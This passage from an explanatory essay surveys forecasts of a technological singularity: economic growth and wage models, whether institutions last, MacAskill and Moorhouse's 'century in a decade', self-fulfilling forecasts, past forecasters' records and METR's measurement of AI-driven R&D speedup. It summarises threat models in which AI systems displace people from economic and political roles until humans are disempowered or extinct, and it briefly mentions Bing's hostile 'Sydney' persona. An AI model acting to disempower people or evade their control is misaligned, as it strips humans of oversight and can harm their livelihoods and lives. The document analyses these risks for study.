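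Although "never" is a very strong claim, a doubling time of one month is a narrow prediction. Suppose a forecaster accepts that growth will jump, and spreads her belief about the new doubling time evenly over orders of magnitude from one day to 15 years. She gives a 69% probability to a doubling time of less than a year, but only 16% to one between half a month and two months. The 69% depends on her choice of range and on her assumption that a jump will happen. Still, a defender of Hanson would do better to argue for "within a year" than for "every month".

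*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to the historical argument because forecasters have no rule for when to extrapolate a trend. It quotes Hanson's 2023 version, in which the economy doubles every few months or faster after a transition of about a decade. The paper argues that people would predict the effect of a 100-megaton bomb on New York from the energy it releases, and nobody would object that economies usually take years to change. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change. Two past jumps can't determine the size of a third, but they are evidence against the idea that growth rates never change much. The manufacturing argument is a better guide to the rate because it identifies a cause, and critics can look for the part of a factory that takes longest to copy.

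### How one unknown can reverse a forecast

Labour's share is the part of a country's income that workers receive as wages. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and land. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the speakers say this share has long been about 60% and ask whether it will shrink once machines can do what people do.

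A standard formula shows why this is hard to answer. Let K be the amount of capital, including AI, and L the amount of human labour. Output is

Y = (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r)^(1/r).

When K and L are both 1, output is 1 and labour's share is 60%. The number r measures how easily machines can replace people. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, as when a machine digs the same ditch as a man with a spade. When r is well below zero, production needs both, as when delivery vans have no self-driving software and need drivers.

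Now suppose K rises to 100 while L stays at 1, so labour's term in the bracket is 0.6 for either value of r. If r is 0.5, K^r is 10 and capital's term is 4, so labour's share is 0.6/4.6, or 13%. If r is −1, K^r is 0.01 and capital's term is 0.004, so labour's share is 99%.

| r | How well machines replace people | Output | Labour's share | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfectly | 40.6 | 1.5% | Unchanged |
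| 0.5 | Well | 21.2 | 13% | 4.6 times as high |
| Close to 0 | Moderately | 6.3 | 60% | 6.3 times as high |
| −1 | Badly | 1.7 | 99% | 2.7 times as high |

A company with a hundred vans and one driver shows why labour's share of income can rise. If the vans can't move without her, another van is worth almost nothing, and the company will pay nearly everything it earns to keep her. But if the vans mostly drive themselves, she adds little to output, and most of the income goes to their owner.

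The value of r also affects growth. At r = −1, the shortage of labour caps output at 1.67 times its original level, however many machines people build, whereas at r = 0.5 there is no such cap. Hanson and Caplan's dispute about bottlenecks is therefore partly about r. Past data suggest that machines and workers have mostly been complements, but those data cover machines that couldn't do most human jobs.

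Wages don't fall in the table because it treats AI as capital. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* treats AI as labour, which could grow much faster than capital. Doubling the American railway network, for example, would be much harder than doubling the hardware that runs AI. Suppose AI raises the total amount of labour to 100 while K stays at 1, and every worker, human or machine, earns the same. With r at 0.5, the wage falls by 36%. With r at −1, it falls by more than 99.9%, as if a hundred drivers were competing for one van. If people then build a hundred times as much capital, the wage returns to its original level. A wage forecast therefore depends on which inputs grow fastest as well as on r.

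### Models of an economy with advanced AI

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) reviews many economic models for results that hold across them. It finds that if machines could do all production, including making more machines, growth would become dramatically faster and labour's share of income would fall. Automating research as well would speed up these changes, but automating research alone might not be enough to cause them. Wages could rise or fall. If output rises 200-fold while labour's share falls from 60% to 0.6%, the average wage doubles. If output rises only 50-fold with the same fall in labour's share, the average wage halves.

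Hanson, by contrast, expects the fraction of income that goes to wages to rise in an economy of ems, but the difference is mostly one of definition. He counts ems as workers who receive wages, while Trammell and Korinek would count machines that do people's jobs as capital. In both forecasts, ordinary humans' wages are a small part of total income.

Pascual Restrepo reached a similar result in "We Won't Be Missed" (2025) for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He distinguished bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. If renting enough computing power to replace an accountant costs $20 an hour, employers won't pay a human accountant much more than that. Restrepo concluded that wages would settle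 at this replacement cost while total output kept growing, so labour's share would approach zero, as in the top row of the table. Hanson's ems also earn roughly what it costs to replace them, which suggests that this forecast doesn't depend on whether the machines are copies of people.

In "Capital in the 22nd Century" (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this reasoning to inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate among people who already own capital. Trammell and Patel thought he was wrong about the past, because adding machines made workers more valuable and reduced the return on owning machines. But they expected him to be right once machines could fully replace workers, because nothing would then limit the owners' gains. They argued that governments would need a steep, worldwide tax on capital to prevent extreme inequality.

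One critic, the technology writer Ben Thompson, doubted that human work would lose its value, because people want things from other people. Economists call such work the relational sector. It might include nursing, teaching and live music, if customers care that a human does it. If people always spend 20% of their income on these services and almost all of that money goes to wages, labour's share of income can't fall much below 20%, however good machines become. If tastes change and people spend only 2%, that minimum drops to about 2%. *What remains scarce after AGI* recommends asking what stays scarce in each possible future, so that economists know what data to collect now. For the relational sector, they could measure how much more people pay for a human service when a machine offers one of the same quality.

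### Slow institutions

These models describe what happens after machines can do the work and people have put them to use. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Max More argued that reaching that point would take a long time, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations before it could change much. He observed that businesses had used computers for decades, but clear productivity gains had appeared only in the previous few years, after companies reorganised their work around the machines.

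The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller version of this argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguished inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt those products, and expected the whole process to take decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around the new power source, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to be especially cautious where mistakes could kill people.

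The speed of change depends on how much AI can shorten slow steps such as permits, construction and safety tests. If a new factory takes ten months to build, and five of those go on steps that AI can't speed up, even an infinitely fast AI can only halve the total time. If those steps take only one of the ten months, the same AI makes the project ten times faster.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that an AI able to do all human work could also set itself up at a company and train the staff, so the company could sign a contract one day and the AI could start the next. This is a good answer to More's example, because the computers of the 1980s couldn't reorganise an office. Alexander considers regulation a much stronger reason to expect delay, but he points out that it has held back even Waymo, which runs driverless cars, for only about five years, and that many jobs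 don't require government approval.

Competition could also weaken the effect of slow institutions, as Hanson argued against Caplan. Suppose a region with 0.1% of the world economy removes its institutional delays and its economy doubles every month, while everyone else grows at today's rate. After ten months its economy would be about as large as the rest of the world's combined. Average institutions would then matter much less than the fastest ones. The region would still have to make nearly everything it needed, because the rest of the world couldn't increase its exports of copper or chip-making machines a thousandfold in ten months. Other countries might also stop the region's growth.

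### Which claims survive a change of assumptions

Sandberg thought one economic argument in *The Age of Em* was fairly robust whatever the sociological details. If people can turn capital almost directly into labour, the economy will probably grow radically, whether the new workers are ems or some other kind of AI. Trammell and Korinek's review supports this. The argument requires machines to do all the essential work, including building more machines. If even one essential task still needs people, growth may stay limited and labour may keep most of the income.

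The forecast that human labour's share will fall is almost as robust, though a strong lasting preference for human services could limit the fall. Hanson's forecast that machine workers will earn little more than they cost to run still holds if the workers are other AI instead of ems, but not if there is a worldwide agreement to restrict copying. He accepted that strong global coordination could prevent very low wages, but doubted that governments could manage the surveillance this would require.

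Forecasts of whether human wages will rise or fall are not robust, because the result depends on the supply of other capital, the importance of natural resources and the kinds of work people keep. The monthly doubling time and any date for the start of faster growth are not robust either. In a 2017 email, published online as *The Age of EM*, Hanson wrote that his forecasts depend little on when ems arrive, but do require society not to change too much before then. Other AI could break that condition by transforming the economy first. He also thought that smarter AI would make the world more complex and harder to predict.

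None of these models can predict how an individual household would fare. If output rises twentyfold and 90% of it goes to the owners of capital, a family with shares in the machines could be very rich, while neighbours who had the same jobs and income before the change could be living on wages, charity or government support.

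## Forecasts of social and political life

Many pictures of the future show today's society with one thing changed. For example, a robot serves dinner to a couple just home from the office and their two children just home from school. But if machines are that capable, it isn't obvious why anyone still goes to an office, or what work the children are learning to do.

The matching antiprediction is that a society after a singularity will differ from ours in more than one important way. Suppose a forecaster lists 20 features of social life, such as marriage, elections, schools and prisons, and gives each an independent 80% chance of surviving in a recognisable form. The chance that more than one disappears, making the antiprediction true, is then about 93%. If she gives each feature a 95% chance of surviving instead, this falls to about 26%. The strength of the antiprediction therefore depends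 on how strong the reasons are for expecting upheaval.

Even if each feature has only an 80% chance of surviving, about 16 of the 20 survive on average. The forecaster should expect a strange society but still predict that any one feature will survive. She shouldn't expect to guess which features will disappear, because a scenario in which four particular features disappear and the other 16 survive has a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

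Real institutions aren't independent, since schools train people for jobs and taxes on those jobs pay for schools. If one institution disappears, others are more likely to disappear too, so these figures understate the probability of both very small and very large changes.

### Why some institutions last

Old decisions can bind people long after the reasons for them have gone. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. In Britain, an Act of 1846 settled a dispute over which gauge to use. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others. Railways keep their gauge because trains have to fit the track, and changing it all would be very expensive. Machines that could re-lay a country's railways in a week would remove most of that obstacle.

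The American Constitution is hard to change for a different reason. Three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment, so 13 states can block one. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill pointed out to Rob Wiblin that a small group in the late 18th century still shapes how Americans govern themselves. Cheap labour and fast research wouldn't win over 13 opposed states. The rule could survive a great deal of new technology, as long as the people who control the army still obey it.

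According to MacAskill, attempts to fix values permanently have tended to break down over time because founders die and courts reinterpret the text. Wiblin added that followers don't believe exactly what their leader did, so the ideas drift. An AI could use backups and error correction to preserve goals exactly for as long as its hardware lasted. If an institution has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If AI cuts the annual risk to 0.01%, that chance rises to 99%. A singularity could therefore make some institutions far more durable than any in history, so forecasters can't safely assume that everything will change.

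One reason for families to continue, regardless of law or cost, is that young children become attached to whoever comforts them. But the comforter may not have to be human. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children lived at home with robots that offered touch and warmth but couldn't speak. Within days the children had formed strong bonds with the robots and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. The experiment can't show that robots would replace parents over a whole childhood, and Jedlička says there is no conclusive evidence of long-term substitution. But the experiment suggests that forecasters who expect families to continue because children need attachment should be less sure that the attachment will be to parents.

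An institution's long history is good evidence for its survival only if the conditions that sustained it are also likely to last. Forecasters should be most cautious about predicting the survival of institutions that exist because human work is valuable, such as trade unions, careers and retirement. They can be more confident about an institution that powerful people want to keep and can enforce by themselves.

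### States and firms that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI plots against anyone.

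This could happen through taxes. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work, a harsh new law that reduces people's earnings by a quarter would cost it 20% of its revenue. If taxes on work supply only 4% of revenue, and taxes on AI companies supply the rest, the same law would cost it 1%. The government may still have moral or electoral reasons to reject the law, but its financial reason is much weaker.

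Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway fits this comparison poorly, because it has earned a great deal from oil and remained democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Its history suggests that losing the need for taxpayers doesn't quickly destroy established institutions, but it is weaker evidence about countries that have never had them.

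Soldiers and police can limit a government's power by refusing to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated forces would remove that limit, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that killed off its followers used to die with them, but it could outlive them if AIs also spread it. Their early example of an idea that machines help to spread is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became part of the training data for new models, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. However, Sydney became famous through human users and journalists who found it entertaining, which weakens the example.

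One system might not correct the failure of another. If wages disappear, for example, the state could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and it would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

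Jedlička mainly objects that hardly anyone in this story resists. He argues that its feedback only makes matters worse, whereas technological upheaval has repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects China, the European Union and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ.

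This is a good objection to the smoothness of the story, but the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived. His examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues also have an answer to his point about different paths, which is that a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't and then have to copy it. If four regions each had an independent 70% chance of disempowering their people, all four would do so only 24% of the time, but competition between them would raise that figure, perhaps by a lot.

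The claim that people lose bargaining power when institutions can manage without their work holds whether companies or governments own the machines, and whether the change takes five years or fifty. The stronger claim, that this loss will be worldwide, permanent and fatal, is much more fragile because it requires resistance to fail nearly everywhere and voters not to use their powers while they still have them.

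### A hundred years of change in ten

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse predict a century of technological progress in a decade in their paper for Forethought, and focus mainly on how this would affect decisions. They imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

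MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to cause trouble because human thought, elections and treaty negotiations won't speed up with it. They compare the result to living through the last hundred years of invention with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A president serving a normal four-year term would face forty years' worth of new technology.

Forethought's researchers forecast a century of progress in a decade, and their forecast has a wide margin for error. They estimate that this pace would require total research effort to grow about 10,000-fold, including a tenfold allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their low projection is that AI research effort will grow ten billion-fold in the ten years after it matches human effort, so the forecast would hold even if that projection were a million times too high. In a summary of their paper,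 they add that the conclusion doesn't require AI to improve itself or companies to keep adding computing power.

The margin only allows for mistakes about the amount of research effort. If experiments, factories and permits limit the rate of progress, even a billion times more thinking might not speed it up enough. The claim that institutions will struggle if technology changes much faster than they do is more robust, because it would hold for a threefold speedup as well as a tenfold one.

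MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of likely problems is less robust. It includes insect-sized drones, disputes over resources in space, and AI that is extremely good at persuasion. They say the list is incomplete and that most of what is coming may be technologies nobody has imagined. Even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the main problems of the following century.

### Good futures without a blueprint

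MacAskill told Wiblin that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of more capable AIs would look like. If the AIs are servants with no rights but have feelings that matter morally, the society is close to a dystopia. If the AIs have full political rights, humans lose control. With 10 billion people and a trillion AIs, equal voting would give humans 1% of the votes. Even if each AI had a hundredth of a vote, humans would have half of the votes.

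In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom sets such problems aside by assuming that technology is close to its limits and people live in safety and plenty under good government. He asks what they would do with their time. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, because machines could also remove the practical reason for exercising, studying, shopping and perhaps much of parenting. For example, a person who runs only to stay healthy would have no need to run if a pill worked better.

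This conclusion doesn't depend on how the machines work. Forecasts of what people would do instead are much less certain, partly because people in Bostrom's world could change their own desires. Someone who could switch off boredom might be happy with a life that would seem empty to us.

Yudkowsky's essays on Fun Theory, mostly written in the winter of 2008–09, offer principles for a good future instead of a plan. One principle is to judge a utopia by a typical day after people have got used to it, not by the moment they hear the good news. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he never had to work again, but he might be miserable two months later. In another essay, Yudkowsky suggests that parts of a good future would probably frighten us, as parts of modern life would shock Benjamin Franklin. If nothing in a utopia disturbs its designer, it is probably her own society with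 its faults removed.

Principles like these are more reliable than a blueprint because they rule out some bad plans without having to identify a good one. They still depend on future minds getting bored, adapting and wanting challenges roughly as ours do. That may be the first assumption to fail if people redesign their minds.

These forecasts differ in how much they assume. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume AI that can replace human researchers. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that can replace people in most economic and political roles. Bostrom assumes machines that can do nearly everything better than people, and a world that has used them wisely. A world that meets his conditions would almost certainly contain the kinds of AI the other forecasts assume, so his starting point can hardly be more likely than theirs.

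A forecast that includes dates and named events has more conditions to meet. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark challenged his audience to "tell me how the world stays normal". He predicted that by April 2027 people working with an AI would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, that by November 2027 autonomous companies would be earning tens of millions of dollars, and that by the end of 2028 AI systems would design their own successors. If each prediction independently had a 70% chance of coming true, the chance of all three coming true would be 34%. The Nobel prediction may also take decades to check.

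Clark's challenge is close to an antiprediction, because few possible futures would count as "normal" when so much is changing. His most cautious forecast, that large parts of the economy would change profoundly in the coming years, could be right even if the machine currencies and data centres in space he also mentioned never appear. But the challenge can make continuity look harder to defend than it is. Someone could correctly predict that people will go on marrying, voting and arguing about taxes, even in a world that Clark would not call normal.

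### Preparing for surprises

If most detailed forecasts will be wrong, preparing for only one of them makes little sense. Avoiding irreversible decisions is safer. For example, MacAskill suggested to Wiblin that a country unsure how the law should treat AIs could adopt rules that expire after two decades, and then start again.

Suppose legislators have a 60% chance of choosing good rules at the first attempt. If the rules are permanent, the long-run chance of having good rules is also 60%. If the rules expire, and legislators then replace 80% of bad ones but mistakenly drop 10% of good ones, the chance rises to 86%. This gain depends on legislators learning something before the rules expire. It also depends on the expiry date. If a century of technological change happened every ten years, rules meant to last for twenty years' worth of change would have to expire after two years.

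Forecasters can also look for measures that help in many futures. Suppose one measure has a benefit of 50 in a scenario with a 10% chance, and another has a benefit of 10 across a range of scenarios with a combined chance of 80%. Their expected benefits are 5 and 8, so the second is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend several measures of this kind, such as building AI tools that help groups make decisions and removing rules that stop officials from using advanced AI. They also recommend spreading data centres and chip-making across several democratic countries, so that no one group controls them all.

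Some measures are useful in one future and dangerous in another. Better surveillance could catch a terrorist making a biological weapon, but it could also help a dictator find his critics. Before adopting such a measure, a government should ask who might control it in twenty years.

Institutions can correct themselves only if somebody notices they are going wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. They also suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

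### Choices that cannot wait

The case for keeping options open has an important exception, because waiting can close an option. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the view that people should solve only the problem of making superintelligence safe and leave every other problem to the superintelligence. Advanced nanotechnology, for example, will probably arrive late, so preparing for it now has limited value. But a group could use a less advanced AI to seize a government before any superintelligence existed to help stop them, and they might control the superintelligence by the time it did exist.

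Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with all the world's power and an 80% chance of ending up with none. It might prefer a guaranteed 20% share. If the value of power to the country rises with the square root of its share, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. Its rival may reason the same way, so both could sign a treaty to share power before the outcome is known, whereas a country that has already won has little reason to sign.

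New treaties take years to negotiate, and the officials who will decide need time to learn about the subject. Forethought expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the previous important one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones countries build later.

Acting early can also bind later generations to mistakes. The framers of the American Constitution had to make a choice that couldn't wait, and later generations have had to live with the parts they got wrong. Early commitments are easiest to defend when they prevent someone else from making a permanent choice. For example, an agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System for the time being would leave later generations free to decide who should settle other stars, whereas a treaty dividing up the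 stars now would make that decision for them.

### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about society can change what happens. Jedlička cites an example from the sociologist Robert Merton in which customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.9 percentage points to that chance. A forecaster who publishes 5% raises the chance to 9.5%, which makes her forecast wrong. Only a forecast of 50% would still be correct after she published it.

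Warnings can instead make the predicted event less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a point. If a forecaster announces 40%, the risk drops to 20%. After many such warnings, she will look badly calibrated because people took precautions and only about 20% of the disasters happened.

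Critics raised this problem about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes the development of AI in detail, then splits into two endings, depending on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6. In one, humanity dies out, and in the other, people go on to settle the Solar System. Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, objected in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast from the magazine Reboot, that the smooth story made events seem inevitable and hid the points where people could change them. One of her friends in AI safety had found the scenario discouraging.

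According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He planned to publish recommendations later, and thought people would understand them better once they saw where events were heading. He also preferred a broad public debate to a few powerful people arranging things in private. Huang thought Kokotajlo underestimated his influence and could have released the recommendations at the same time.

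Neither of them had measured how the scenario affected its readers. A friend's discouragement is some evidence that it can put people off acting, but a frightening story can also make a reader write to a politician. Jessica mentioned a theory that confident forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of Clinton's supporters at home, though she admitted it was hard to confirm. Which effect a story has probably depends on whether the reader can see something useful to do.

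Huang preferred scenario planning, in which an organisation works out several possible futures and decides what it would do in each. Jessica imagined a version of *AI 2027* in which readers could make different choices and see the results. A forecaster can do something similar with numbers by giving a disaster a 40% chance if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they adopt a particular law. Both figures can stay correct after publication, and the difference between them shows how much the law would reduce the risk.

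Jedlička thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could cause an upheaval before any such technology exists. He calls this a "social singularity", in which people's reactions are strong enough to redirect the development of AI. In one version, they stop the technology, which would make the original forecast self-defeating. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their work or their independence to it. He could easily be wrong about these two camps, but his broader claim that people will react to what they expect as well as to what has happened is much more likely to be right. He doesn't say how strong a reaction would have to be to count as a social singularity, or when to expect one.

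Clark also wants people to see themselves as making the future. He told his Oxford audience that they could either explore the future or "retreat from the present", by which he meant dismissing what AI can already do. He thinks societies that ignore rapid progress will react too late, as many did when COVID cases were growing exponentially. Accepting that progress, he says, would let them decide what AI is for, including whether to reserve some computing power for science that markets would neglect.

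His advice assumes continued progress, though. Clark said that slowing AI development would probably be good if countries could do it together, but that companies will keep competing without such an agreement. His own company is one of them. If every leading developer assumes that nobody will slow down and acts accordingly, that forecast becomes more likely to come true.

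## How such forecasts have fared

Nobody can check forecasts of life after a singularity yet, because no singularity has happened. But researchers have assessed the accuracy of long-range forecasts of ordinary change, and some forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive and how fast it would improve are now old enough to check.

### Long-range forecasting in general

In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking officials, journalists and academics to estimate the probabilities of events in their fields. Over two decades, 284 experts gave him about 28,000 forecasts. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. As a group, the experts scored slightly worse than someone would have by giving every answer one chance in three.

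This doesn't mean that they knew nothing, because overconfidence can make a real expert score worse than a maximum-entropy prior, the flat forecast that gives every answer the same probability. A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), square the gaps and add them up. Lower scores are better. With three possible answers, the flat forecast always scores 0.67. An expert who gives her favourite answer 70% and the others 15% each scores 0.135 when she is right and 1.235 when she is wrong, so she needs to be right 52% of the time to beat the flat forecast. If she is right 45% of the time, which is well above chance, her average score is still worse.

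Most of Tetlock's questions looked only a few years ahead, and the experts' accuracy fell close to chance for forecasts about five years out. Hickman adds in *How Not To Predict The Future* that Tetlock didn't compare these experts with superforecasters, the people who did best in later forecasting tournaments. An American intelligence research agency ran one such tournament, and Tetlock's team won the first two years so easily that the agency cancelled the remaining years. This shows that some people forecast much better than others, but again mostly on questions that would be answered soon.

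In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed what researchers knew about forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. He found that most of them are hard to score because forecasters had worded them vaguely and seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rival forecast to compare them with. The record was too poor to show whether long-range forecasting works.

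In 2022 the research group Arb collected 453 predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and judged 384 of them clearly right or wrong. Of these, Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 24%. It is hard to say whether 47% is good without knowing how likely the predictions were to come true by luck. Clarke did very well if his typical prediction had a 10% chance, but no better than luck if it had a 50% chance. Predicting in 1960 that people would still drive cars in 2000 was much less risky than predicting a city on the Moon.

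The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in 2045, published predictions for 2009 and 2019 in a 1999 book. He later judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009, or 86%, correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge predictions from the same book, they rated those for 2009 much lower than Kurzweil had, and judged more than half of those for 2019 false. Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same year, so the extra decade probably explains much of the difference in their accuracy.

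All of these forecasts covered periods when people made nearly every discovery, so they can't show what happens when machines do. They are still a reason for modesty, because people who struggle to foresee twenty years of ordinary change are unlikely to do better when each year brings more change.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge wrote in March 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. On a plain reading, his forecast failed, because in March 2023 nobody could build a machine that beat the best humans in nearly every field, though the best chatbots could pass many professional exams.

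The word "means" in Vinge's forecast is open to interpretation. If a company builds a superintelligence in 2028 with methods and chips much like those of 2023, his defenders could say that people already had the means in 2023 and needed five more years to use them, though nobody could have checked that at the time.

Vinge also gave a second version of his forecast, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. To avoid a moving deadline, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That range runs to the end of 2030, but he didn't say how surprised he would be if the event fell outside it. Such words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. In the 1960s Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to turn similar phrases into probabilities, and according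 to Hickman, "probable" could mean 30% to one person and 80% to another.

Suppose Vinge meant that he was 90% sure superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, with each year equally likely, and gave 5% to earlier dates and 5% to later ones. If it hasn't arrived by December 2026, about 14 of the 90 percentage points remain for the years through 2030, compared with 5 for later dates. He should then be 73% sure that it will arrive by the end of 2030. He could reasonably have started with other numbers, but in this example, four more years without superhuman intelligence would count against his forecast much more than the last twenty have.

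I. J. Good did worse on dates. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and no one did. But a single failure at odds only slightly better than even is weak evidence against a forecaster.

Some of Vinge's other claims are easier to check. He predicted that if the singularity was not coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement needed, and nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall around then, but chip makers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors side by side, and AI companies now train their models on such chips.

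Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building pure AI. That looks wrong if amplification means implants or better brains. But he counted a person with a good computer as amplified intelligence, and by that standard a researcher who works with an AI assistant is an example of the easier route. The two routes have so far been harder to separate than he expected.

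### The pace in 2026

Vinge expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after working for 11 weeks with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

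Anthropic combines scores from many tests into an index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks is also about double the earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

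Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. If the separate causes simply add up, AI accounts for a rise from 1 to about 1.7.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The two figures can both be roughly right, because a company moves about twice as fast if AI makes 55% of its work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged.

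The estimate could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low for the near future if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion.

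Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback, but argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster.

A doubling at one company, measured by tests, is far less than a tenfold speedup in technology generally. But it suggests that improvements in AI are now helping to produce more improvements, which is the first requirement for an intelligence explosion. To find out whether each gain makes the next one easier, METR would need to repeat the measurement. If the pace kept rising over several years instead of staying near double, AI's help would look more like an explosion than a one-off boost.

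### The antipredictions of 2008

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky predicted that aliens would have no sense of humour, and that an intelligence explosion would take either less than about a week or more than about a century. Neither prediction has really been tested, although chatbots now tell jokes and AI has improved over a period of years.

The prediction about humour was about aliens, and none have been found. Chatbots learn from human writing, including jokes, so their humour is very weak evidence about minds that developed without humans.

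The reasoning behind the prediction, that humour is rare among possible minds, has done less well. Someone who applied it to AI in 2008 would have given joking machines a tiny probability. That forecast would have failed because it left out how people would make the machines, an objection that Shulman and Gyges raised in other forms. A fairer test would use AIs that had learned to communicate with each other without any human text. If they developed something like jokes, humour would look like a generally useful trait, and the antiprediction about aliens would be much weaker.

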